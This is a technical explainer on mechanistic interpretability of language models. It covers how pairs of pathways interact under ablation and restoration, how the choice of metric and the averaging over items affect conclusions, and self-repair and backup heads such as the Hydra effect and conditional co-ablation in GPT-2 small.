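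*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The margin was the average score of the valid endings minus the average score of the others. Removing MLP 1 lowered it by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction was +0.216. Each of these MLPs partly compensates for the removal of the other. MLPs 0 and 2 had an interaction of −0.391, which makes sense if MLP 2 uses the output of MLP 0 and loses part of its input when MLP 0 is removed.

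The interaction can be interpreted only alongside the drops. A network that ignores A and computes $M = 4b$ has drops of 0, 4 and 4, and its interaction is 0, as in the additive network. If a third source can supply the answer alone, all three drops may be 0, which makes the interaction 0 even if A and B are both working backups. When the joint drop is clearly above zero, dividing the interaction by it gives a convenient scale, on which the toy rules score 0, +1 and −1, and MLPs 1 and 2 score about +0.2.

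A negative interaction doesn't always mean that the network needs both parts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also used sentences in which GPT-2 small has to name the recipient of an object. Earlier research had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Removing those 26 lowered the margin by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than removing the 26 alone. The other heads therefore raised the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was in place and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed. The interaction of −2.52 came from this reversal, which is visible in the four margins but not in the interaction alone.

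### Restoring pathways instead of removing them

A researcher can also begin with both pathways removed and put them back. The gains are

$$G_A = M_{-B} - M_{-AB}, \qquad G_B = M_{-A} - M_{-AB}, \qquad G_{AB} = M - M_{-AB}.$$

$G_A$ uses the run without B because that is the run in which only A is present. Substituting the margins gives

$$G_{AB} - G_A - G_B = -I,$$

so the same four runs produce an interaction of the opposite sign:

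| Rule | $G_A$ | $G_B$ | $G_{AB}$ | $G_{AB} - G_A - G_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Saturating | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |

Under the saturating rule, restoring either pathway alone recovers the full margin, and restoring the other adds nothing. Under the joint rule, restoring one pathway has no effect until the other is also restored. A published interaction is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers say whether they removed or restored pathways.

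In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the difference between the two directions to classify connections inside a network. Heimersheim and Nanda had described AND and OR gates, and Chen, Yang and colleagues add the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately. They built all three in a tiny transformer with two attention heads. The heads' summed output $x$ passes through a function based on ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second head outputs 1.5.

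| Gate | Function | Both heads | Without first | Without second | Without both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

AND, OR and ADDER gates correspond to the joint, saturating and additive rules. Removing one connection at a time reveals every input to an AND or ADDER gate but can miss the inputs to an OR gate. Restoring one at a time reveals the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but can miss those of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore do both, and label a connection AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do.

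The labels were checked in GPT-2 small on the recipient task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second AND connection made little further difference, while removing a single OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a clearly larger effect than removing one. The OR connections into a component also tended to come from heads that earlier research had assigned the same function, while AND connections came from heads with different functions. We would expect this if OR gates join interchangeable routes.

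The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the removal search keeps many more than the restoration search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the removal results and be mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers, which reduced the problem in their tests but doesn't guarantee that the two searches are equally strict. Measuring the gain and the drop for each pathway avoids the cut-off, because $G_A - D_A = I$.

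The sign reverses exactly only if removal and restoration use the same four runs, and in ordinary activation patching they often don't. Suppose B is a later component that only passes on A's signal. Removing either one destroys the answer, so the drops for A, B and both are all 4, as under the joint rule. If the researcher instead starts from a damaged input and restores A's activation while leaving B free to respond, B recomputes its output from A's restored signal and the answer returns. Restoring B alone also restores the answer. The gains for A, B and both are therefore all 4, which looks like the saturating rule. To measure A's gain without B, the researcher has to hold B at its neutral value.

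### Interaction in estimates for single components

Patching a single component involves an interaction too, because the rest of the network plays the part of B. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compare the two directions of activation patching. The drop from inserting another prompt's activation into a run on the original prompt is the natural indirect effect, or NIE. The gain from inserting the original activation into a run on the other prompt is the pure indirect effect, or PIE. They prove that

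$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT},$$

where INT is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Since INT is a drop minus a gain, its sign is the opposite of $I$.

The two estimates can differ greatly. On the recipient task, these were the results for two heads in GPT-2 small, using prompts with unrelated names as the other input:

| Head | Drop when removed | Gain when restored | Gain minus drop |
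|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | 0.294 | 2.575 | +2.281 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 1.082 | 0.020 | −1.062 |

The head in layer 9 copies the recipient's name into the answer. It ranked first of the 144 heads by gain and twelfth by drop. The head in layer 5 helps the model detect which name occurs twice, and it ranked nineteenth by gain and second by drop. It does almost nothing alone because its output is useful only to later heads, which also need the rest of their input. Both rankings are correct, but gain measures how much a head can do in a damaged network, while drop measures how much an intact network loses without it.

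The difference between gain and drop doesn't identify the other components involved. Head 10 in layer 10 had a gain of 0.481 and a drop of 0.113, which suggests that something else in the intact network compensates when this head is removed. Removing the obvious candidates, the three main heads that copy names, changed this head's drop by only about 0.015, so the compensation must come from elsewhere, or the difference must have another cause. To find out whether two particular pathways compensate for each other, the researcher has to remove them together.

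Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the joint drop for any set of components equals the sum of the single drops plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. Two pathways have one interaction term, while three have four and need eight runs to measure them. Ten separate components would have 1,013 terms and need 1,024 runs. Grouping components into two pathways keeps the experiment manageable but doesn't show what happens inside each group.

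The choice of the other prompt can make the interaction disappear. In the toy model, a replacement that supports the opposite answer lowers the margin from 4 to 0 when applied to either pathway alone, and to −4 when applied to both. The drops are 4, 4 and 8, so the interaction is 0 under all three rules.

A similar loss of contrast occurs in GPT-2 small. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues took the replacement activations from prompts with unrelated names, the rankings of heads by drop and by gain correlated at 0.509. When they instead swapped the two names, so that the other prompt supported the opposite answer, the correlation was 0.919. They attribute the higher correlation to the greater similarity between the prompts, since a patch that changes little can produce little interaction. The toy rules suggest that the correlation may also be higher because the swapped prompt supplies evidence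 for the wrong name instead of removing evidence for the right one.

### Two routes from a year to a fact

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) carried out a version of the four-run experiment on facts that change over time. A model should complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with "Real Madrid", but with "Juventus" if the year is 2020. They used prompts of this form from TempLAMA, a dataset of dated Wikidata facts, with years between 2010 and 2020. Each prompt began with five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years. They kept a subject and relation only if the model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers.

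The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. To find out how the year reaches the answer, Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to it from different parts of the prompt, nine neighbouring layers at a time. They found two main routes:

- On the subject route, the tokens of the subject's name read the year in the early to middle layers. The final position then reads the subject, which by now carries information about the right club for that year.
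- On the direct route, the final position reads the year itself from the middle layers onwards, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer.

Both routes start from the year in the prompt, so they support the same answer on every prompt, and there is no need to construct inputs on which they agree. The routes are defined by which positions are allowed to read the year, and they may share heads and MLPs.

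For the main test, the researchers blocked attention to the year in every layer, from every later position except the ones they wanted to keep:

| Condition | Positions that can read the year |
|---|---|
| None | No later position |
| Subject only | The subject's tokens |
| Direct only | The final position |
| Both | The subject's tokens and the final position |
| Full | Every later position, as in the unmodified model |

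They measured the margin of the right answer over the right answer for another year, such as Real Madrid over Juventus. The gain from a condition was its margin minus the margin under "none". This is the restoration direction, and additive routes should satisfy

$$G_{\text{subject}} + G_{\text{direct}} = G_{\text{both}}.$$

In Llama, Qwen and Ministral, the two single gains summed to within 5% of the joint gain, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for testing four models. In the DeepSeek model, the sum was significantly smaller than the joint gain, by 7%. This corresponds to a slightly negative interaction in the removal direction, about −0.07 of the joint effect. The DeepSeek model's routes thus work a little better together than separately, but they are much closer to the additive rule than to the joint rule.

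Among the items for which at least one route raised the margin, each route did so by itself in 73 to 82% of cases, depending on the model. These figures count any gain above zero. When Niwa and colleagues required a gain of at least 0.1 to 0.3, the share fell to between 42 and 66%. A gain also doesn't show that one route is sufficient for the right answer, because the margin can rise and still be negative.

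The balance between the routes depended on the kind of fact. The table gives the subject route's share of the two single gains:

| Relation | Subject route's share |
|---|---|
| Position held | 64–75% in all four models |
| Employer | About 50% |
| Member of sports team | 20–46% in all four models |
| Owned by | 14–34% in three models |

The facts that relied more on each route tended to be the same across models. The difference between positions and sports teams also appeared with two other interventions, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of blocking attention. Inserting the subject's representation from another year's prompt had a larger effect on political and other positions, while inserting only what the final token reads from the year had a larger effect on sports teams.

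The "both" condition still blocked other positions from reading the year, so it recovered only part of the year's full effect: 70% in Llama, 79% in Qwen, 90% in Ministral and 69% in the DeepSeek model. Niwa and colleagues blocked those positions in all four of the conditions they compared, so their result shows that the effects of the two routes add up when no other route is available. In the unmodified model, a third route might make up for the loss of one of them, in which case removing that route would reduce the effect by less than opening it had added. Two more runs on the otherwise intact model would test this, one blocking only the subject route and the other blocking only the direct route.

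They also tested whether weakening the subject route strengthened the direct one. They replaced the subject's representations with versions that contained no information about the year, then inserted a signal from another year's prompt into the direct route. The part of the change that passed through the final position's MLPs increased, but this isn't evidence of compensation, because it increased by the same amount when they replaced the subject's representations without inserting anything. After they subtracted this effect, the direct route's contribution changed by between −0.045 and +0.010 of the difference between the two years' margins, and none of the four estimates was clearly different from zero.

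The study covers one prompt format, English text and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Word order matters especially, because a token can attend only to what comes before it. If the year came after the subject, the subject's tokens couldn't attend to it and the subject route would not exist.

### Redundancy inside a pathway

The effects of two pathways can add up even if the components within each are redundant. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for this kind of redundancy in Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3. The task was to determine whether an object was in a picture. Many questions named an absent object that often appears alongside the ones shown, so the model's learned associations support "yes" while the image supports "no".

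The researchers added enough noise to the image's tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored the original output of one attention block or MLP at a time. They assigned a component to the "grounding" pathway if restoring it helped the right answer more when the model had originally answered correctly, and to the "hallucination" pathway if the reverse was true. The pathways had 6 to 30 components.

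Their method, Conditional Pathway Analysis, then restores a whole pathway at once and compares the result with the single restorations:

$$R = \frac{|G_{\text{pathway}}|}{\sum_i |G_i|}.$$

They calculated this ratio for both pathways in all five models, separately for correct answers and hallucinations. The 20 ratios ranged from 0.07 to 0.69. Their mean was 0.32, so restoring a whole pathway changed the margin, on average, by about a third as much as expected from the single restorations. Since these are gains, a ratio below 1 points to redundancy, as under the saturating rule.

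A low ratio can have other explanations, though. The formula uses the size of each effect but not its sign, because most effects of grounding components turn negative when the model hallucinates. But some effects in the same pathway have opposite signs even when the model answers correctly. If one component adds 3 to the margin and another subtracts 1, the joint gain is 2 and the denominator is 4, so the ratio is 0.5 even though the effects are additive. Components that pass a signal along a chain also lower the ratio, because restoring an early one also restores the later ones, so the denominator counts the same signal several times.

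The ratio also depends on pathway size. If $k$ components carried the same signal and any one was enough, the ratio would be $1/k$. The highest ratio, 0.69, came from a pathway of 6 components, and the lowest, 0.07, from one of 30. The results make some redundancy plausible, but the mean ratio of 0.32 does not measure how much there is.

Redundancy inside a pathway can distort the four-run test. If the researcher removes only some of pathway A's components and the rest can carry its signal, $D_A$ will be small and B will appear to have taken over. The single-source prompts help prevent this mistake.

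### Margins, probabilities and accuracy

The choice of outcome measure affects the interaction as well as the single drops. The table shows this for the additive rule, assuming that only two answers are possible and that the model guesses when the margin is 0:

| Measure | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.5 | +0.280 |
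| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | +50 points |

The saturating network has the same accuracies, so accuracy can't distinguish a pathway that contributes half the margin from one that contributes nothing until the other fails.

The distortion can also go the other way. Suppose the model has a fixed preference of 3 for the competitor, so the four margins are 1, −1, −1 and −3. The contributions still add, and the interaction in the margin is 0. But accuracy is 100% in the intact network and 0% in the other three runs, which looks like the joint rule. The interaction in the probability is −0.24. Whether an additive network seems to have redundant or jointly necessary pathways can depend on how far its intact margin is above zero.

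The mathematics behind this is the curvature of the outcome measure. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes that the other prompt makes to the component's output and to everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the average second derivative of the outcome measure. If the measure responds linearly to the two changes, the interaction is 0. Probability flattens out as it approaches 1, so the first removal costs little and the second costs more. Near 0 it flattens out in the other direction, and once the first removal has brought the probability down there is little left to lose.

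Doubling a small change in the scores roughly quadruples the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution of answers has moved. Two connections with independent effects would therefore appear to interact. Chen and colleagues used KL divergence to compare removing one connection with removing two. This comparison can show that the second removal matters, but an interaction calculated from it would be too positive for an additive gate.

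When Liu and colleagues halved the outputs of the grounding pathway, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points in any of the five models. When they removed the pathway entirely, accuracy fell to 50 or 51%, which is chance. They take the first result as consistent with redundancy inside the pathway. It is equally consistent with each component contributing part of a margin so large that reducing it barely changes accuracy.

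Accuracy alone also doesn't show how the answers changed. With the grounding pathway at half strength, the larger InternVL3 model wrongly reported absent objects in 8% of cases instead of 20%, yet its accuracy rose by only 2 points, so it must have missed more of the objects that were present. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 100 questions, but the margin on each question would have shown whether the model was becoming less inclined to answer "yes" overall.

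The margin is the best main measure for the four runs because it is closest to the sum that the residual stream computes. It isn't perfectly linear, because the network rescales the stream before converting it into scores, so removing a large contribution can change the scale for everything else. The margin shows whether a pathway was contributing, but accuracy is also worth reporting because it shows whether the model still gives the right answer without that pathway.

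### Averages over different kinds of items

Very different collections of items can have the same average drops:

| Items | Average $D_A$ | Average $D_B$ | Average $D_{AB}$ | Average $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the additive rule | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Half depend only on A, half only on B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Half follow the saturating rule, half the joint rule | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If half of the items depend only on A and half only on B, no item uses both pathways. If half follow the saturating rule and half the joint rule, every item has a strong interaction, but the positive and negative values cancel when averaged. Computing the drops and the interaction separately for each item distinguishes these cases. A plot of $D_A$ against $D_B$ would show one cluster if all items were additive, and two clusters near the axes if each item relied on a single pathway.

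A precise average doesn't rule out such a mixture. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts of the gain from restoring a head was larger than the average gain for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit. The averages still had narrow confidence intervals because there were 1,000 pairs of prompts.

Niwa and colleagues also compared the sum of the single gains with the joint gain for each item. The difference had a median close to zero in every model and a typical size of 0.05 to 0.07. The median joint gain was 0.34 to 0.81, so for most items the single gains added up to roughly the joint gain. But for 9 to 19% of items the difference was 0.25 or more, which is large relative to the median joint gains. Some facts may therefore involve a real interaction that doesn't show in the average.

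Comparing items can also suggest compensation where there is none. In all four models, facts that relied more on the subject route relied less on the direct route, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.62. But the researchers expressed each route's effect as a fraction of the same total, so a larger share for one tends to mean a smaller share for the other, even without compensation. Testing for compensation requires weakening one route on a given item and measuring whether the other route's effect changes.

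## Accounting for self-repair and backup components

When an ablation causes only a small drop, the four runs described in the previous section can't show whether the other pathway was already supplying enough for the answer or something changed in response. This is true even when the runs show a strong interaction.

### The same margins from a different mechanism

A fourth toy rule shows why. Under the backup rule,

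$$M = 2a + 2b + r, \qquad r = \begin{cases} 2b & \text{if } a = 0 \\ 2a & \text{if } b = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term $r$ is a *backup component* that contributes nothing while both signals are on, so the intact network is additive. On an agreeing input, ablating A removes its contribution of 2, but the backup adds 2, so the margin stays at 4. Ablating both pathways leaves a margin of 0. The drops are 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 4 for both, as under the saturating rule.

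The backup rule and the saturating rule give the same margin for all nine combinations of +1, −1 and 0, so no experiment that only changes the two signals can distinguish them. The researcher has to intervene on the backup itself by *freezing* it, which means holding it at its output from the intact run so that it can't respond to an ablation. On the agreeing input, that output is 0. With A ablated and the backup frozen, the margin is 2.

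This difference matters when measuring how much each component contributes in the intact network, but not when checking only whether the model still answers correctly without A. B contributed 2 before the ablation, so treating the margin of 4 after ablating A as B's original contribution would overstate it by a factor of two.

### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define two effects of replacing a component's output. Let $c$ be the component's intact output, $\tilde c$ its replacement, and $o$ the intact outputs of all the other components. Written for the margin, the effects are

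$$\text{total} = M(\tilde c) - M(c), \qquad \text{direct} = M(\tilde c, o) - M(c).$$

The total effect of ablating a component includes any resulting changes in later components. The direct effect excludes these changes by holding everything else fixed, so only the component's own contribution to the output changes. If the replacement is neutral, that change is roughly the negative of what the component was adding.

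Rushing and Nanda measure *self-repair* as the difference between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta M - \Delta \text{DE}.$$

Here $\Delta M$ is the total change and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. They use the logit of the correct next token, but the formula also works for a margin. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For pathway A under the backup rule, self-repair is 0 − (−2) = 2.

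The table applies the formula to all four toy rules. For the additive and backup rules, it assumes that pathway A writes directly to the output. For the other two, it assumes that a later MLP reads both signals and produces the whole margin.

| Rule | $\Delta M$ when A is ablated | $\Delta$DE | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Saturating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
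| Joint | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The saturating network has no self-repair, although A is redundant there, because its MLP outputs 4 both before and after the ablation. In the joint network, the formula gives a negative value because the MLP has lost an input it needs. Rushing and Nanda call a negative value downstream breakage when the component has a positive direct effect.

An ablation can also cause breakage and repair at the same time. If it makes one later component add 1 less and another add 1 more, the formula gives 0. A value near zero therefore doesn't show that later components were unaffected by the ablation.

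The formula is also of little use for components away from the final position, such as the MLPs that enrich the vector for "France". McGrath and colleagues point out that these components have no direct effect, because their output can reach the answer only through a later attention head. The formula therefore just returns their total effect, and the researcher has to find out which later components responded.

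### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported backup behaviour in GPT-2 small in 2022, on the recipient task. McGrath and colleagues then looked for it in factual recall, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The prompts did not include the answer. They replaced the output of one attention block or MLP at a time with its output on other prompts. They averaged over 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results.

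They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also damage layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. They traced the difference to two kinds of response:

- A later attention block contributed more. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of the one in layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.
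- Late MLPs, which had been lowering the score of the most probable token, lowered it by less.

These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention blocks accounted for more of the response to ablations in earlier layers, while at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

Self-repair involves a backup only in the Hydra effect. It can also occur when ablating a component stops a later one from partly cancelling its output, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the margin, a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, and nothing else contributes, so the margin is 0.3. Ablating the early component also stops the MLP from subtracting, so the margin falls to 0. The direct effect changes by −1 but the margin changes by only −0.3, which gives self-repair of 0.7. The early component is necessary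 because no second route supplies the answer, even though the formula counts 70% of its direct effect as repaired.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might cause networks to develop backup components. This model has backups despite training without dropout, so dropout isn't required, though it may still increase their number. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage.

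They ablated whole layers, each of which may contain dozens of heads with different functions. A later layer could appear to compensate because one head did so or because many changed slightly. Removing an entire layer is also a severe disturbance, which might itself have caused the response.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on the kind of text the models were trained on. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of its training data, replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and measured the logit of the correct next token. For many heads, the replacement changed this logit less than the head's direct effect implied. The pattern also appeared in other model families and sizes, especially in later layers.

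Most heads matter on only a few tokens. To avoid averaging over text where a head did nothing, Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair remained but was incomplete, and ablating the heads usually still made the model's predictions worse.

Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Some heads in Pythia-410M showed no clear relation between direct effect and loss. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor correction factor for an individual prompt, and researchers have to measure the repair on "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is" directly if they need to know how much occurred.

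#### Rescaling

Some of the repair came from normalization rather than from any head or MLP. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a factor $s$ proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. The network then divides by a smaller factor $s'$, which enlarges everything that remains.

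If nothing but this rescaling responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head was adding 0.5, and $s/s'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the original logit and increases the loss from ablating the head to 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

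A margin is much less sensitive. Subtracting the formula for one answer from the formula for the other gives the same equation with $M$ in place of the logit. With a margin of 4 and the same head adding 0.5 to it, the rescaling adds only 0.08, and the margin falls by 0.43. The equation can also be written as

$$M_{\text{ablated}} = \frac{s}{s'}\,(M + \Delta\text{DE}).$$

Since $s/s'$ is positive, the final rescaling can change the size of the margin but not its sign, so it can't keep "Paris" as the answer if the ablation has put "Rome" ahead. The rescaling steps inside earlier layers can affect the sign, because they change the inputs to the heads and MLPs there.

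For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda compared three replacement values on the tokens where the head mattered most. The final LayerNorm scale shrank on 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. For another last-layer head, followed only by the final LayerNorm, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. This is a further reason to prefer a neutral value to zero.

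Across many layers, rescaling compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda call this a directional estimate because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct effect. Under either reading, most of the measured self-repair had other causes.

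#### Neurons and later heads

Much of the response in the last MLP came from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that best compensated for an ablated head restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons often lowered the right answer's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards.

The neurons that responded varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. Freezing a fixed handful of neurons would therefore miss much of the response. Freezing the whole MLP is safer, but it also stops any useful computation that depends on the ablated head.

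Rushing and Nanda offer a tentative explanation for why later heads compensate. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough guess, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Ablating an early head that writes the right name therefore leaves more error for later heads to correct. Some heads fit this account. For example, one GPT-2 Medium head contributed less when the researchers added its output back into its own input.

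Rushing and Nanda, however, report from informal observation that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If so, the copying pathway in the French example may have fewer backups than the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small. None of these experiments used prompts that state a fact the model also knows, so we don't yet know how much compensation occurs on agreeing inputs of that kind.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

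The best-studied backups come from the recipient task, which researchers call indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The margin is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Wang and colleagues found three name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" from the final position and raise its score. They also found eight backup name-mover heads, which do this more strongly once the name movers are ablated.

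Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this exchange in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by setting the three name movers' outputs to zero and recording what each group of heads added directly to the margin. The last component row below is the margin minus the heads' direct contributions.

| Component | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
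| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| MLPs and everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers added almost as much as the entire margin, yet removing them reduced it by only 0.28. Self-repair was −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of their direct effect. Self-repair probably also helps explain why one of the main name-copying heads ranked first by gain but only twelfth by drop in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments.

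The eight backups accounted for only about half of the compensation. The other half came from the 133 heads outside both groups, which went from lowering the margin to raising it. Some of this is probably anti-erasure, since the 133 include head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppressing head discussed earlier, which has less to suppress once the name movers no longer promote "Mary". Gong and colleagues used each run's own scaling factor, so rescaling may also have contributed to the changes in the backups and the other 133 heads.

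The backups were already somewhat active before the ablation, and they responded gradually. When the researchers scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.05 to 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and finally 0.10. The switch in the toy rule is therefore a simplification.

#### Freezing the backups and ablating them

With the name movers ablated, freezing the eight backups at their intact outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. If the backups had been the only source of compensation, freezing them would have lowered it to about 0.05. By this measure, their response accounts for about a quarter of the self-repair, compared with half when measured by their direct contributions. Components after a frozen backup can still respond, and their compensation may explain the difference between the two estimates.

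The control makes the figure of 0.57 less certain. Freezing random sets of eight heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 over four samples of prompts. The loss from freezing the backups is less than one standard deviation above that average.

Joint ablation gives clearer evidence:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
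| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat the name movers as one group and the backups as another, the interaction from the previous section is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, more than half of the joint drop of 1.30. Ablating random sets of the same size had roughly additive effects.

After the name movers are ablated, ablating the backups causes a further drop of 1.02, while freezing them causes a drop of 0.57. Ablation has the larger effect because it removes everything the backups contribute, while freezing removes only what they added in response to the loss of the name movers. Their contribution before that loss should be close to the remaining 0.45.

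Even with all eleven heads ablated, a margin of about 1.27 remains, and GPT-2 still ranks the right name higher on 71% of prompts. Something else must be supporting "Mary", so the documented backups are an incomplete list of what can compensate.

### Searching for components that become important

A backup that does nothing in the intact network is hard to find because, as Gong and colleagues prove, it can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate twice, once with a chosen set of primary components in place and once with that set removed. A candidate scores highly if ablating it has a larger effect on the output when the primary set is removed.

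Let $S$ be the primary set, here the three name movers, and $u$ a candidate head. Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits, and let $z$ with any other subscript be the logits after ablating the components named there. The score is

$$\text{score}(u) = E\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - E\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

The function $E$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$E(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

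where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$. This is the variance of the changes, with more weight on tokens the model considers likely. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a value of 0, as it should, because that leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

In a model with two possible answers, a change of $d$ in the margin has size $p(1-p)d^2$. Under the backup rule, the intact margin of 4 gives $p = 0.982$. Removing the backup changes nothing while A is present but lowers the margin by 2 once A is gone. Its score is therefore about 0.018 × 4 = 0.07, compared with 0 for an irrelevant component.

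The subtraction removes whatever importance the candidate already had. It also captures every interaction between the candidate and the removed set, including those involving several name movers at once. For 141 candidate heads, this took 283 runs over the prompts, not counting the intact run. Measuring the interaction with each name mover separately would have taken 567 runs and still missed the interactions involving several of them.

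#### How well the search works

In GPT-2 small, the method ranked the documented backup heads above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, so a randomly chosen documented backup had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen other head. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.603.

As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. Using these sets as $S$ gave an average AUC of only 0.40. The result therefore depends on which heads the researcher removes, not only on how much this disturbs the model.

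These figures are from the latest version of the paper, which gives inconsistent AUCs for the best baseline that uses only the intact model (0.815 in the main comparison and 0.665 in the appendix). The AUC for conditional co-ablation is 0.941 in both places.

The top of the list can be unreliable even when the AUC is high. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed, since freezing the top eight caused a loss of 0.90, more than freezing the documented set did. But a large loss from freezing isn't enough to identify backups. Eight heads selected with a gradient method caused a loss of 1.36 when frozen, and none was a documented backup.

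Wang and colleagues identified the backups partly by ablating the name movers and seeing which heads changed, so methods that work similarly have an advantage when scored against those labels. Gong and colleagues addressed this by defining a second reference set using only attention patterns and contributions in the intact model. Three of its five members were documented backups, and the AUC was 0.983. This makes it less likely that the original labels produced the result.

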